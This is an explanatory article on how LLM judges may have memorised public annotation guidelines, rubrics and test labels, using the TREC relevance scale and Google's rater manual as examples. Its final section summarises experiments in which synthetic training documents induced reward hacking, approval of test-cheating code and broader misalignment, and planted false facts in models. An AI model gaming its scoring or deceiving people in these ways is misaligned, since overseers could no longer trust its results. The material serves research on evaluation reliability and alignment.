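# Contamination and memorised guidelines in language models used as judges

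## What does it mean for a judge model to have seen its instructions before?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. An LLM judge is such a model used to assess text. It receives a text and a set of criteria, and returns a score, label or preference that a person would otherwise supply. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines the practice as evaluation by LLMs "based on predefined rules, criteria, or preferences". Judges working from written criteria now score much of the free-form text that models produce, including summaries and medical conversations, according to *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026). Developers also use judges to improve models during training, and researchers use them to label data.

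People who read a judge model's score take it to reflect the criteria in the prompt. Many of those criteria are public, and so are many of the test sets that people have labelled with them. A model trained on web text may therefore have trained on the same rules it later receives as instructions, and perhaps on the correct answers too. Here, "seen" means only that the text was in the training data. The model may not be able to reproduce the text, and the text may not influence its judgements.

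### What a judge receives

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists a judge model's inputs as the item to assess, the criteria, a format (one item at a time, two side by side, or a whole list) and sometimes a reference answer. The model outputs a result, with or without an explanation.

A judge usually receives its criteria as a rubric, a short statement of what each score means. The rubric is often based on a guideline, the document that human assessors use to learn how to label. Guidelines can be long. Three political-science codebooks collected in *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) range from about 600 to 3,900 words.

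A more compact example comes from web search at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual comparison of search systems. Assessors read a query and a passage that a system returned for it, then grade the passage from 0 to 3. A 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query, and a 1 means it seems related but does not answer it. A 2 means it contains some answer, perhaps an unclear or buried one. A 3 means it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

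In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, for this job. Their prompt contains the query, the passage and the four definitions, which are worded almost exactly as they were for the human assessors. It adds a few steps (consider the likely intent of the search, how well the passage matches it, how trustworthy the passage is) and ends with a request for a single whole number.

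*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the query "do goldfish grow" from the TREC data as an illustration. If a search system returns a passage explaining that goldfish keep growing all their lives in a large enough tank, a judge should give the passage a 3.

### How people check a judge

Researchers usually check a judge by running it on items that humans have already labelled and measuring how closely the two sets of labels agree. Chehbouni and colleagues describe the logic as convergent validity, meaning that researchers accept a new measure because it tracks one they already accept.

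Percentage agreement overstates how well a judge performs when one label is common. To convert its relevance scale to yes or no, TREC counts 0 and 1 as not relevant and 2 and 3 as relevant. By that convention, about 73% of the graded passages in the 2019 passage data are not relevant, so a judge that always answered "not relevant" would agree with the assessors about 73% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement P_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at their usual rates:

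κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 passages as relevant or not relevant. The person marks 30 as relevant and the judge marks 40. They agree on 25 relevant passages and 55 that are not relevant, so the observed agreement, P_o, is 0.80. By chance, both would say "relevant" in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of cases and "not relevant" in 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. A judge that always answered "not relevant" would agree with this person on 70 passages, but its kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 0.70.

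A kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is conventionally called moderate agreement, and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. People don't reach perfect agreement, a kappa of 1, either. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators graded 1,994 answers to questions, and the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.801.

Correlation, the other common measure, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two sets of scores rise and fall together, even if they never match. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points lower than people do, which gives it a correlation with them of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Search researchers often rank the competing search systems once by the human labels and once by the judge's, then correlate the two rankings instead of the individual scores. In the UMBRELA study, GPT-4o had a kappa between 0.31 and 0.37 on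 the four-point scale across five years of TREC data, while the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.87 and 0.94.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, found an even stronger contrast with a very small model, FLAN-T5-large. On the 2023 data, its kappa was 0.06, hardly better than chance, but its rank correlation with the human leaderboard was 0.87. A judge can evidently rank systems nearly correctly while mislabelling many passages, so a good leaderboard is weak evidence about the rule the judge applied to any one passage. Kappa tests the labels more strictly, but it also compares only outputs, so it doesn't measure how the judge arrived at a label.

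### Three kinds of contamination

An LLM acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next fragment of text over trillions of fragments, mostly from the web. Developers then tune it on example instructions and human feedback, and may tune it again after release on what users type. Contamination means that the training data includes material an evaluation assumes the model has not seen, and it can happen at any of these stages.

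Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, divide contamination into three kinds. Guideline contamination means the model trained on a dataset's annotation guidelines. Raw text contamination means it trained on the dataset's texts without labels. This is common because many datasets consist of Wikipedia articles or news stories that are also standard training material. Annotation contamination means it trained on the labels.

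They regard leaked test labels as the worst case, one that completely invalidates an experiment. If only the training labels leaked, comparisons with other models that used the same training data remain fair, but nobody can still claim that the model did the task without examples.

A licence on a dataset does not guarantee that a model hasn't seen the dataset's annotation guidelines. Sainz and colleagues give the example of ACE 2005, a dataset for extracting information from news, weblogs and conversations. *ACE 2005 Multilingual Training Corpus* (Walker, Strassel and colleagues, 2006) is distributed under a user agreement, and its ISLRN registry entry (2014) lists a price of 4,000 US dollars for non-members. But the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Entities* (2006) are free on the consortium's public website, where any web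 crawler can collect them.

Sainz and colleagues argue that a model trained on the guidelines has an advantage over one that was not, and that this matters most in zero-shot and few-shot tests, where the model gets no labelled examples or only a handful. A zero-shot result should show what a model can do with a brief description of the task, but detailed guidelines add rulings on borderline cases and worked examples that the description leaves out. Their position paper does not measure how large the advantage is.

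Worked examples also make guidelines harder to classify. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that guidelines may contain explicit pairs of item and label, which brings them close to annotation contamination. It also extends guideline contamination to include instructions for evaluators. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a leak counts as contamination only if it gives a signal about the correct label of at least one test example. General familiarity with the rules of a task would be hard to count as contamination on that definition. The broader definition is more helpful for someone who wants to know whether a judge follows its prompt, since they need to know whether the judge was already familiar with the rules.

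All three kinds are possible in the goldfish case, because the four-point scale is public, the passages come from web pages, and TREC publishes the assessors' grades. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models they studied may have been trained on those grades, which could inflate agreement through memorisation. They leave a rigorous audit to future work.

### When the contaminated model is the judge

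Sainz and colleagues had in mind a model that takes a test. If it has trained on the answers, its own score is too high, but its rivals' scores are unaffected. Other people's measurements depend on a judge, so a judge that works from an older, memorised version of its guidelines can shift the scores of everything it grades.

Measurement theory, which Chehbouni and colleagues borrow from the social sciences, distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error makes an instrument unreliable, so that it gives different readings of the same thing. Systematic error makes it invalid, because the readings are off in a consistent direction or capture something other than the intended concept. A judge that applies a remembered rule instead of the written one makes systematic errors, and running it again will not expose them.

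A second judge may not expose them either if it learned from the same web pages. Han and Kim had five current models from three companies score the same items, then rewrote the parts of the rubric on which the models disagreed most. The models then agreed with one another more on a set of news summaries, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The experiment did not test for contamination, but it does show that agreement among judges is a poor substitute for comparing their scores with those of human experts.

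Contamination first causes problems when a researcher validates a judge model against human labels. If those labels come from a public test set, the judge may have seen them in training, so what Sainz and colleagues wrote about leaked labels also applies to the judge's kappa. The researcher then assumes the same kappa on new material, which has no labels for the judge to remember.

Guideline contamination is less clearly harmful. Human assessors study the guideline before they start, and nobody considers that cheating. A judge that has memorised the guideline may be a better judge if the researcher wants to apply that same guideline. Memorisation causes harm when the researcher changes a rule, or writes a rubric that is similar to a well-known one but differs on some point, and the judge keeps applying the version it memorised.

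### Four routes to the same label

Three kinds of learning are easy to confuse. Memorised text is a specific document, such as the TREC scale, that the model can reproduce at least in part. Memorised labels are specific pairings of an item with its grade. An internalised concept is a general idea of what "relevant" or "toxic" means, which the model formed from many sources and could have formed without seeing the guideline or the test set. A judge might draw on any of these three, as well as on its prompt. Suppose a TREC assessor also gave the goldfish passage a 3.

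| The judge draws on | Why the goldfish passage gets a 3 | On a passage that nobody has labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The rubric gives a 3 to a passage with the exact answer | Works, by the rules in the prompt |
| The remembered guideline | TREC's published scale has the same definition | Works, by TREC's rules, whatever the prompt contains |
| Remembered labels | TREC's file of grades has a 3 for this pair | Nothing to recall |
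| A general idea of relevance | Anyone with this question would want this passage | Works, by the everyday meaning of "relevant" |

The answer "3" alone doesn't let us tell the rows apart. The same problem arises in labelling political texts. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write that a correct prediction may come from the written definition, from prior associations with the category's name, or from examples in the prompt. Conventional evaluation cannot separate these sources because they normally imply the same answer. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that most evaluation criteria for safety judges match what a model would learn in training anyway.

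Common practice increases the overlap. Han and Kim used the published annotation guidelines of three benchmarks as their starting rubrics, and the UMBRELA prompt nearly duplicates the public scale. In both cases, the first two rows of the table are almost the same text. One alternative prompt that Farzi and Dietz reproduce from the UMBRELA software invites the judge to use its "internal knowledge" to judge relevance.

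The routes lead to different grades on some items. A passage on how to choose a goldfish tank, with nothing about growth, is a 1 on the TREC scale, which counts as not relevant. Many people would call it relevant in ordinary speech, and a judge working from the everyday idea might well give it a 2. Yu and colleagues found errors of this kind in four small open-weight models, which graded between 45% and 67% of passages higher than the assessors had. The models seldom gave a worthless passage the top grade, but they often called it marginally or moderately relevant. Either a loose internalised concept of relevance or mere sensitivity to shared words would produce that pattern. The same study has direct evidence for the second explanation, since placing the query at the start of an irrelevant passage often raised its grade.

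Halterman and Keith compare how two projects that record political events define a protest. The Crowd Counting Consortium includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, but the CAMEO coding scheme excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model with one fixed idea of a protest cannot apply both definitions correctly.

Mistakes in the human labels can also help distinguish remembered labels from the other routes to a grade. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a query about the daily life of Thai people for which an assessor had given a 3 to a passage about the Thai flag. GPT-4o gave it a 0, and they thought the model was right. A judge reciting the remembered label would have answered 3, so on this item at least, remembered labels did not determine the grade. The example can't show whether GPT-4o used the written scale, a remembered scale or common sense, because all three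 would have led to a 0.

Newer test data help with only part of the problem. Farzi and Dietz concentrated on the 2023 collection, the most recent one available to them, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on its labels. But the assessors in 2023 used the same four-point scale as those in 2019, so a model that had never seen the 2023 labels could still have memorised the guideline. To tell whether a model is following the remembered guideline or the prompt, a researcher has to make the two disagree, as Mishra and colleagues did when they attached each definition in their codebooks to the wrong label.

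## How do guidelines, rubrics and labels get into training data?

A judge can rely on a memorised rule only if the rule was in its training data. The web text in most large training sets comes from crawls, above all Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Crawlers treat guidelines and label files like any other text.

### Guidelines and rubrics on public pages

A well-known example is the manual Google gives to the contractors who rate its search results, of whom there were about 16,000 in 2023. They grade a page's quality from Lowest to Highest and, separately, how well a result meets the searcher's needs, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, that Google published the full text in 2015, and that the current edition has 182 pages.

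Copies of Google's *General Guidelines* are also available outside Google's website. The 2019 edition is in the records of a US House subcommittee because the company Genius attached it to a written statement, and the marketing news site PPC Land hosts the 2025 edition. Google distributes the manual as a PDF, and many web corpora keep only text from HTML pages, so some models' training data may include the manual mainly as quotations in blogs and news articles.

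Search researchers also post their instructions online. TREC (2024) posted its rules for judging which questions help a reader decide whether to trust a news article, and OHSU, a university in Oregon, hosts the 2007 rules for judging passages about genomics.

Research papers are another source. *SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduces a set of language-understanding tests, prints its instructions to crowd workers for each task in an appendix. The UMBRELA paper prints its judge prompt, which is also in the accompanying software. Papers are common training material. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a test question and its correct answer in a training corpus, copied from an arXiv preprint. A rubric in an appendix could enter training data the same way.

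### Labels and tuning sets

NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, makes the conference's labels openly available. A TREC label file gives a query number, a document identifier and a grade, but no text. To recall a passage's grade from such a file, a model would have to connect the identifier with the passage's text, which it might have learned from a separate file. Datasets that put the text and the label on one line make recall much easier.

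Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions, requires many tasks, and existing test sets are a convenient source of them. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected instructions for more than 1,600 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) lists tasks from a related collection. Several of these tasks, with 6,400 training examples each, come from the benchmarks Quoref and WinoGrande.

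The instructions in these collections can be small guidelines. One of Wang and colleagues' instructions, reprinted in *Unnatural Instructions* (2022), asks for questions that test whether a reader knows who or what a pronoun refers to. It explains what makes a good question and forbids questions with more than one answer. A model tuned on such material sees the rules alongside worked answers, and the rules appear in the same part of the input as a judge's rubric. Sainz and colleagues consider contamination less frequent at this stage because researchers normally have to document their tuning data to publish. This reason applies less to commercial models, whose developers seldom disclose the data.

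### User inputs and synthetic data

Anyone who runs a judge through a commercial service sends it the rubric and the items, and sometimes labelled examples, with every call. Sainz and colleagues argue that companies have a strong incentive to examine what users type and to retrain a model where it does poorly. Whether a provider may do so depends on its terms. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers not to publish their data and labels until the annotation experiment is over. But holding back publication won't help if the provider trains on the calls, a risk researchers can avoid by running a model on their own computers.

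Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. The *Unnatural Instructions* project gave a model a few of Wang and colleagues' tasks as examples and had it produce new ones. If the model that writes the text has memorised a test set or a guideline, parts of it can reach the model trained on that text, even if the trained model's developers never collected the original. A judge's preferences can also reach the systems it grades through model-written training text.

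Even official labels may now depend partly on a model's output. For some labels in NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track*, assessors judged only documents that the LLM-based tool UMBRELA had graded above 0, and in some conditions they also knew the grade.

### What searches of training data have found

The most direct way to show that a model was trained on a text is to find the text in the training data. Sainz and colleagues describe an early case from 2021, when Dodge and colleagues searched C4, a web corpus that Google had used to train its T5 models, and found the test portions of several benchmarks. The crawler had picked them up from the code-sharing site GitHub.

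Current tools can search far more text. Xu and colleagues built a compressed index of 46 terabytes, which anyone can search for an exact string through a web page. The index covers two training corpora, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. According to *Gaperon* (2025), DCLM was part of the pretraining mix for the open model OLMo 2.

To measure contamination, Xu and colleagues cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated the share that occurs at least once in the corpus:

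η = strings found in the corpus / all strings in the item

They called an item dirty if η was 80% or more and clean if it was below 20%. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for five of the 24 benchmarks they checked.

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Crawl of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| SQuAD (reading passages) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
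| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The SQuAD figures are for the passages, which come from Wikipedia, so they may reflect only raw text contamination. Across all benchmarks, though, 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. The rise for GSM8K and AIME shows how an initially clean test set gets onto the web as people copy and discuss it.

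Exact search misses reworded copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these in the open training data of a later model, Olmo 3. They turned texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and had an LLM judge check the closest pairs. They found an equivalent task for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. They also found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, word for word, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected this.

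### Searching for a guideline

All these searches looked for test items. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports on 91 datasets. Its database records what share of the training, development and test portions leaked, but has no entry for guidelines. No published search seems to have looked for a judging guideline or rubric.

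The closest precedent is *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of tasks modelled on invented languages. The researchers searched several open corpora for pieces of their task rules and found only very short matches. One would expect few matches, because they had written the rules themselves. They remarked that a rigorous check would be a substantial research project in itself.

A basic version for a public guideline would be less work. A researcher would take one edition, remove the page footers and line breaks left by the PDF, cut the text into 50-character strings and calculate η as Xu and colleagues did. Each rule needs its own score. If a blog reprints one of the 182 pages in Google's manual, the whole manual scores only about half a per cent, even though every rule on that page is in the corpus. The researcher would then open the matching documents to see whether they are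 official copies, papers that print the rubric, or unrelated pages with similar wording.

As a control, searching for sentences that first appeared in Google's September 2025 edition would show how often ordinary wording matches by chance, because the newest crawl in Xu and colleagues' index dates from March 2025. Searching for sentences that differ between older editions would show which editions the corpus contains, and an embedding search could also find paraphrases. The result would apply only to models trained on that corpus. When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can only probe the model itself.

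### Why filters miss guidelines

Before training, developers try to remove test material with a decontamination filter, which usually discards any document that shares a long sequence of words (an n-gram, where n is the length) with a test item. The definition of a match varies widely. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, report that GPT-3's developers looked for one shared sequence of 8 to 13 units, depending on the test, while GPT-4's developers checked three random 50-character strings per item. In their own comparison, across 13 benchmarks and seven models, methods missed contamination that had raised scores if they required sequences longer than eight tokens (words or parts of words) or ignored sequences that occurred only once in the training data.

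Filters miss guidelines mostly for a simpler reason, which is that they don't search for them. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a training corpus, reports that a filter run over about 62 million documents found 243 that matched items from nine benchmarks. That filter would have let through a complete copy of Google's manual. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a more thorough audit, with 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks, but those items also consisted only of passages, questions and answer options.

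Developers could add guidelines to the list of material they filter out of training data, but they may see no reason to, especially if they use the narrow definition of contamination in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, which doesn't cover guidelines. They may also want to keep some guidelines in, because a chatbot that can explain how Google rates pages is useful to people who run websites.

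Even a filter that checks for guidelines would have trouble with paraphrases. NIST's *English Relevance Judgements* gives an older TREC rule, under which a document is relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use information from it. UMBC's lecture slides *Test Collections* word the same rule differently. The two sentences share at most four consecutive words, "a report on the", so a filter that requires a match of eight or thirteen words would miss the paraphrase.

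Spiesberger and colleagues measured this gap for programming problems by running published filters, including those for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, on the reworded duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Nobody has run the same test on guidelines, but the filters match words the same way whatever the subject. They miss almost all translations, because a rule in Chinese shares almost no words with its English version. Some projects write guidelines in both languages from the start, including *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation.

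### Canary strings

People who publish a test set can make filtering easier with a canary string, a long random identifier that they put in every file. Developers can then drop any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has trained on some text that included it.

The method depends on developers filtering for the string and on copies retaining it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, has a canary string, but Sainz and colleagues recount that parts of it accidentally got into GPT-4's training data and that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to evaluate the model. A paper that quotes three test questions normally omits the string, as does a paraphrase or translation. A canary also cannot be added to copies already in circulation, so if Google put one in its next edition, the copies that leaked in 2008 would still lack it.

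### Old and new versions

It also matters which version of Google's manual a model has learned. In December 2022 Google added experience to expertise, authoritativeness and trust as qualities that raters had to look for. In November 2023 it simplified the definitions on the Needs Met scale (Tucker, 2023), so a judge that has memorised the earlier ones has learned a different rubric. Since January 2025 raters can give the Lowest grade to a page whose main content comes from automated tools and adds little value. Other revisions hardly matter, such as the September 2025 edition, which Google described as a "minor update" (quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*).

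The old editions remain online, and nothing in them shows that a rule has since changed. The change log in the January 2025 edition goes back only two years. The public text may not match what raters were using at the time, since Google (2015) announced that it would not update the public document with every change.

TREC's Health Misinformation Track changed the questions it asked assessors from year to year. TREC (2020) asked whether a document answers the search question and, if so, whether the answer is yes or no. TREC (2021) asked instead whether the document supports or discourages using a treatment. In its 2022 instructions, TREC returned to yes and no, added "unclear", and had assessors compare documents with one another in a second phase. All three versions are still on the track's website.

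The older TREC rule about writing a report also differs from the four-point passage scale. The passage on choosing a goldfish tank is not relevant on that scale, but it might well be useful in a report on how goldfish grow, which would make it relevant under the older rule. A model could have learned both rules under the name TREC.

Researchers now use models to revise guidelines, which will add to the number of versions. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a model labels a set of texts by an existing guideline, and a judge model then uses the disagreements with the human labels to propose changes to the wording. If researchers publish the revised guidelines, later models may train on several near-copies of the same rules. Older versions have had more time to spread across the web, so a model may well have memorised an outdated rule better than the current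 one.

A judge with web access can look up a guideline while grading, even if it hasn't memorised it. A training cutoff before the guideline's publication doesn't prevent this, and the judge may find an old edition as easily as the current one. A researcher who wants the judge to work only from the prompt has to switch off its search tool, or at least keep a record of the pages it opens.

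## Can a document read in training later act as an instruction?

Finding a guideline in a training corpus does not show that it affects the model's judgements. For that, researchers have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the documents and one without, and compare them. They have done this with book passages, test questions, invented facts and descriptions of how an AI system behaves. Some of these experiments measure whether a model can reproduce a text and others measure whether it acts on the content, either of which can happen without the other.

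### What makes a text memorable

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a definition of memorisation that later studies still use. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given the k tokens preceding it in the training data, produces exactly that string when it always picks the most probable next token. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which had been trained on the Pile, and asked for 50 tokens (about 25 words) at a time.

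Larger models, more copies in the corpus and longer prompts all made extraction more likely. A tenfold increase in model size raised the extraction rate by 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), completed 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one. The sample was chosen to over-represent repeated text, so these rates are far higher than for ordinary web pages. The lower bound for the whole corpus was 1%.

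Texts with many copies may also be easier to learn for other reasons, such as simple wording. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ruled this out by choosing at random which texts to plant and how often. They pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each planted text. More copies still led to more memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. Memorisation of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

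In a commercial model's training data, a public guideline is mixed with far more text. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies among 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies among the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. But commercial models are usually much larger than Wei and colleagues' models, so they probably need fewer copies. The small guidelines in instruction-tuning collections are also better timed, because models train on them after pretraining.

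Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. In models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of memorised sequences grew as a power of model size, with exponents from 0.39 to 0.83, so a model ten times larger memorises roughly 2.5 to 7 times as much. The kind of text made a bigger difference. After one pass, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised 0.015% of sequences from general web text and 4.6% of sequences from emails. Borkar et al. attribute much of the memorisation of emails and chats to duplicated and templated text. Judge prompts are also templated, since the same rubric comes before every item. A provider that fine-tuned a model on its users' inputs could train on thousands of copies of one rubric.

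Models can memorise very long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered two whole novels, *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested only fourteen books, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in general. Length alone evidently wouldn't prevent a model from memorising Google's 182-page manual, but a lack of copies in the training data might. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models seldom memorise texts with few duplicates.

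A text can affect a model's predictions before the model can recite it. In one of Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made its words measurably easier to predict, but exact reproduction increased only with 16 or more. Failing to extract a guideline from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing from it.

### Acting on a description

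Out-of-context reasoning is a model's use of information that was in its training data but is not in its prompt. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a case very close to guideline contamination. A model trains on a paper that discusses a labelled dataset but includes no examples from it. Later, the model receives an unlabelled item from the dataset and uses facts from the paper to guess the label.

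Their experiment used seven fictitious chatbots, each with one task. One, called Pangolin, answers in German, and another gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of the chatbots but not on any examples of their responses. Then they gave it a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it performed the right task. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

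Accuracy was 2% before fine-tuning and at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies of each description, a difference that Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise. They then trained on 300 paraphrases of each description, written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Rewording a tenth of the training documents was enough to beat the model before fine-tuning. Examples of other chatbots performing other tasks did not help unless the data also contained paraphrases. Berglund and colleagues did not determine why paraphrases help.

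An accuracy of 17% is low, but the descriptions caused the improvement, and accuracy increased with model size. The tasks were easy in one respect, because GPT-3 already knew how to answer in German. An unusual grading rule would be a harder test, since the model would have to learn the rule from the description.

Even the smallest models learned to recall a description of what a chatbot does, but acting on the description was harder and improved more with model size. A judge that can quote a guideline may therefore still fail to apply it.

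The best accuracy fell to 9% when the prompt replaced the chatbot's name with an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant", and the model had to combine two documents to find the task. A judge is usually in an easier position, because its prompt often names the task or repeats phrases from the guideline. Many judges also write out their reasoning before grading, which gives them a chance to recall the rule.

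Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news outlets. For 40 of the chatbots, further training text showed which outlet was right. When one outlet was right at least 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's description for the remaining 20 chatbots at least 92% of the time. Similarly, a model trained on old and new editions of a guideline could favour whichever edition agrees with the rest of its training data. However, this experiment tested only recall, and early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

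Further training can turn a weak effect into a strong one. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, on the chatbot descriptions and then rewarded it for positive film reviews, with a much larger reward for any review in German. After 500 training steps, the model answered in German 88% of the time, although the prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model that had not trained on the Pangolin descriptions never learned to get the larger reward. Developers who tune a judge on human labels might strengthen a memorised guideline in the same way, if it helps the judge predict those labels. This is speculative, because the experiment rewarded a language rather than a grade.

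### Larger sets of planted documents

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried the idea with much more text in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. One set described a fictional world in which Claude often does this, and the other a world in which Claude never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

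In the largest model of the series they tested, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. A version of Claude Haiku changed similarly. Each set did not have the expected effect in one other model. Realistic post-training (the tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant) weakened the effects and removed nearly all of the most harmful ones. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and consider the volume of text a key limitation, with 92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other.

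Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such training plants a fact. For each invented fact, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with as many web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight chat model, on the mixture. One invented fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. The model usually relied on the planted facts in an evaluation that included indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Warning the model in the prompt that its training had included something false reduced this only slightly.

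Training on many different kinds of documents worked better than training on simple paraphrases of one text. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

A public grading scale should be fairly easy to plant by this standard. It is a convention, so learning that TREC gives a 3 to an exact answer contradicts nothing else the model knows. But a model could know TREC's rule as a fact without adopting it for its own grading. Slocum and colleagues did not test norms, and they list this as a limitation of their study.

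In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested something closer to judging. They trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They then showed the model coding answers that cheated the tests, told it that another AI had written them, and asked questions such as whether the output reflected good behaviour. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 100 for approval. The model trained on the documents approved more than the original Llama did.

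Training documents can therefore change how a model assesses someone else's work, even when they are not in the prompt. But this was far from a test of a judge, because the model received no rubric and gave no grades, and the documents promoted an attitude rather than setting out a scoring rule.

Models that learn to cheat in training can become misaligned more broadly, for example by deceiving people. Jose and Stastny intended the documents to prevent this, but models trained on them ended up more misaligned than models without them. A different set of documents, which linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, did shape the model's ethical answers after the same training. Jose and Stastny, who tested only one base model, suggest that planted documents create new associations more easily than they override existing ones. If that holds for judging, a model should learn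 an invented scale more readily than a guideline that redefines a familiar word such as "toxic".

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. They then trained both on mathematical reasoning and coding. The models differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but showed no consistent differences in ordinary chat or in tasks where they acted as agents.

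Judging prompts also vary in how closely they resemble a guideline the model trained on. A prompt that reproduces most of a public scale closely resembles the guideline, which makes it more likely to affect the grades than if the prompt only asked the model to rate an answer's quality.

### Which guidelines are likely to have an effect?

Google's manual meets many of the conditions under which these effects appear. Several editions are online, and blogs, news articles and marketing sites explain its rules in their own words. By contrast, a corpus may contain the instructions that OHSU posted in 2007 for judging genomics passages only once, in one wording. If so, a model probably cannot recite them, and the experiments give little reason to expect it to apply them.

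The TREC passage scale falls in between. Research papers and software repeat it in almost the same words, which helps models memorise it. But Berglund and colleagues' result with identical copies suggests that repetition alone does less to make a model act on a rule.

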